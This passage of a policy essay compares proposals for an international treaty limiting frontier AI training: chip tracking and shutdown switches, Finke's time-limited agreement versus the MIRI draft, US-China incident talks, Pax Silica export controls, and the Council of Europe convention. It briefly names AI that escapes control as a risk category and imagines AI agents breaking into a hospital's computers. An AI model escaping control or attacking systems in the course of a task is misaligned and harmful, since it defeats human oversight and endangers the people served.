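Governments could also develop ways to check compliance with an agreement before deciding what it should limit. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for this, and the first three stages of the MIRI plan follow a similar order. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start tracking chips now, pay for trial inspections that use satellite images, and develop chips that can report their location and activity.

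Most of this work requires little trust and would be useful under several kinds of agreement. However, it does not slow AI development, and governments could avoid limits by continuing to ask for better tools. It also gives states advance notice of possible inspections. A government that expects to declare its chips may hide some beforehand, so tracking has to begin well before the agreement takes effect.

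Some researchers would build the guarantee into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's AI data centres, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them. Like snapback, these would quickly penalise a country that broke the agreement, in this case by directly limiting its ability to train AI. A government that slowed down first would be much safer if it could stop its rival from continuing.

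Whoever controls the same switch could also use it as a threat in an unrelated trade dispute, and it would do nothing about chips that a government had hidden. Today's chips are not ready for this role because their owners can refuse software updates and a determined government could probably defeat their security. The MIRI draft therefore begins with inspectors who have physical access to the chips, and leaves shutdown switches as an option.

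### Deciding how the limits end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes imposing limits first and settling the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

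The model for a staged AI agreement is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which states committed to research before agreeing on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order, putting a limit before research, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. Governments would not need to solve every safety problem before agreeing to a limit, and they could learn from how it worked.

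Finke warns that an end date also creates a risk that developers who expect the agreement to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare for rapid expansion. A government that wanted the limits to end might block both the conditions and the extension. The MIRI draft instead lasts indefinitely, and every member of the Executive Council must agree to an amendment, so the United States or China could keep the limits in place by refusing to relax them.

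The two proposals also differ sharply on withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. A member could then respond if an outsider began to catch up. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. A state could hardly protect itself from a rival by leaving on those terms, so the right to leave has little practical value. The rule might discourage small states from leaving, but it is hard to see who would make the United States or China hand over their chips.

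### How long to wait for trust

Preparation can make an agreement more likely to last, but progress in algorithms and chips makes it harder to enforce. Suppose an agreement signed today has a 30 per cent chance of lasting, and each year of preparation adds 15 percentage points. The table shows the overall chance of success if the chance that the controls still work falls by 20 or 40 per cent a year.

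| Years of preparation | Chance that the parties keep the agreement | Success if controls weaken slowly | Success if controls weaken quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 45 | 36 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 38 | 22 |
| 3 | 75 | 38 | 16 |

If weakening is slow, the parties should prepare for two or three years, but if it is fast, they should sign at once, even though the agreement would probably fail. These figures are invented and leave out the chance of a disaster during the wait.

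Waiting builds trust only if the parties use the time to test each other's good faith. The stages can also overlap. Governments can track the chips in their own territory while diplomats negotiate, and delay is especially harmful to this work because every month adds more chips to find later.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have slowly taken some early steps. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

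The United States and China reached their next major agreement in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, and that the talks left out controls on chip exports. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

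The channel was still not operating just before the leaders met again in November, according to the American government broadcaster VOA. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

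After the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this promise, so neither government has a written commitment to hold the other to.

These steps cover small parts of stages one and two of the MIRI plan. The September and November agreements did not include a promise against AI cyberattacks, regular reports on powerful systems or advance notice of training runs. An incident channel would still be useful on its own. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick explanation could keep the Chinese government from treating the break-in as an attack. Mandatory reporting by companies would also give governments information they would later need for verification.

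Leaving chips out of the talks avoided a repeat of the 2024 dispute. But it also removed the most valuable thing Washington could offer in exchange for Chinese limits on AI.

### Chip controls and Pax Silica

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would together keep chips from states outside the agreement, but the United States currently uses its export controls against China. On 16 November it announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. The rule took effect three days later, on the day of the Shenzhen summit. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using those chips remotely. Beijing threatened countermeasures.

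The United States is also building a coalition around the supply chain. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten signatories belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies for AI. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on subjects including security, supply chains and policies that encourage innovation.

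Pax Silica could help a later agreement because its members have promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The records they would need for this could also help inspectors find chips. But the declaration's aims are to protect the supply of AI technology and encourage growth, and a limit on training would serve neither. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, are not among the ten signatories, so the group does not by itself control the most important parts of the supply chain.

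China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI, according to VOA. American officials have said that Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any country. A coalition that leaves out China can still make it harder to recruit China later. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

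The chip controls also give the United States something to offer. It could let Chinese companies use advanced chips in monitored data centres if China accepted inspections and limits on training, and withdraw that access if China broke the agreement. Without such an offer, the controls will probably make China less likely to participate, even as they slow its AI development.

### The Council of Europe convention

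The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its minimum participation clause requires at least five signatories, including three Council members, to ratify the convention before it takes effect.

Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party can either apply the same obligations or use other measures to address the risks, and it must declare which it has chosen. This option made it easier for governments with different views on regulation to sign. But because private companies build most frontier models, two parties could accept the same treaty and impose very different duties on frontier developers. The convention also does not require parties to cover activities that protect their national security.

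It neither limits training nor tracks chips, so it provides little of what the MIRI draft requires. It could help governments gain experience in supervising AI, but its treatment of companies would be a poor model for a training limit, because a developer that faced a strict limit in one country could move its work to another that had chosen weaker measures.

### Objections to slowing down

VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also says that people have to watch it carefully. Before the September summit, he asked American companies not to slow down because he wanted to keep the US lead over China. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

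Xi's public position is less clear than Trump suggests. He has called for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with either a fast or a slow pace. Beijing has mainly objected to restrictions that it believes the United States uses to hold China back. A limit that applied equally to both countries would answer part of that complaint, but China might still suspect that it would preserve the American lead.

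These positions leave room for the incident channel and for sharing ways to test models, which Bessent expected the dialogue to cover, but much less for a training limit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told The Straits Times in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thought that confidence in the American lead had made Trump more willing to hold talks. But a halt would require the United States to give up that lead, so the same confidence may prevent the talks from reaching stage four.
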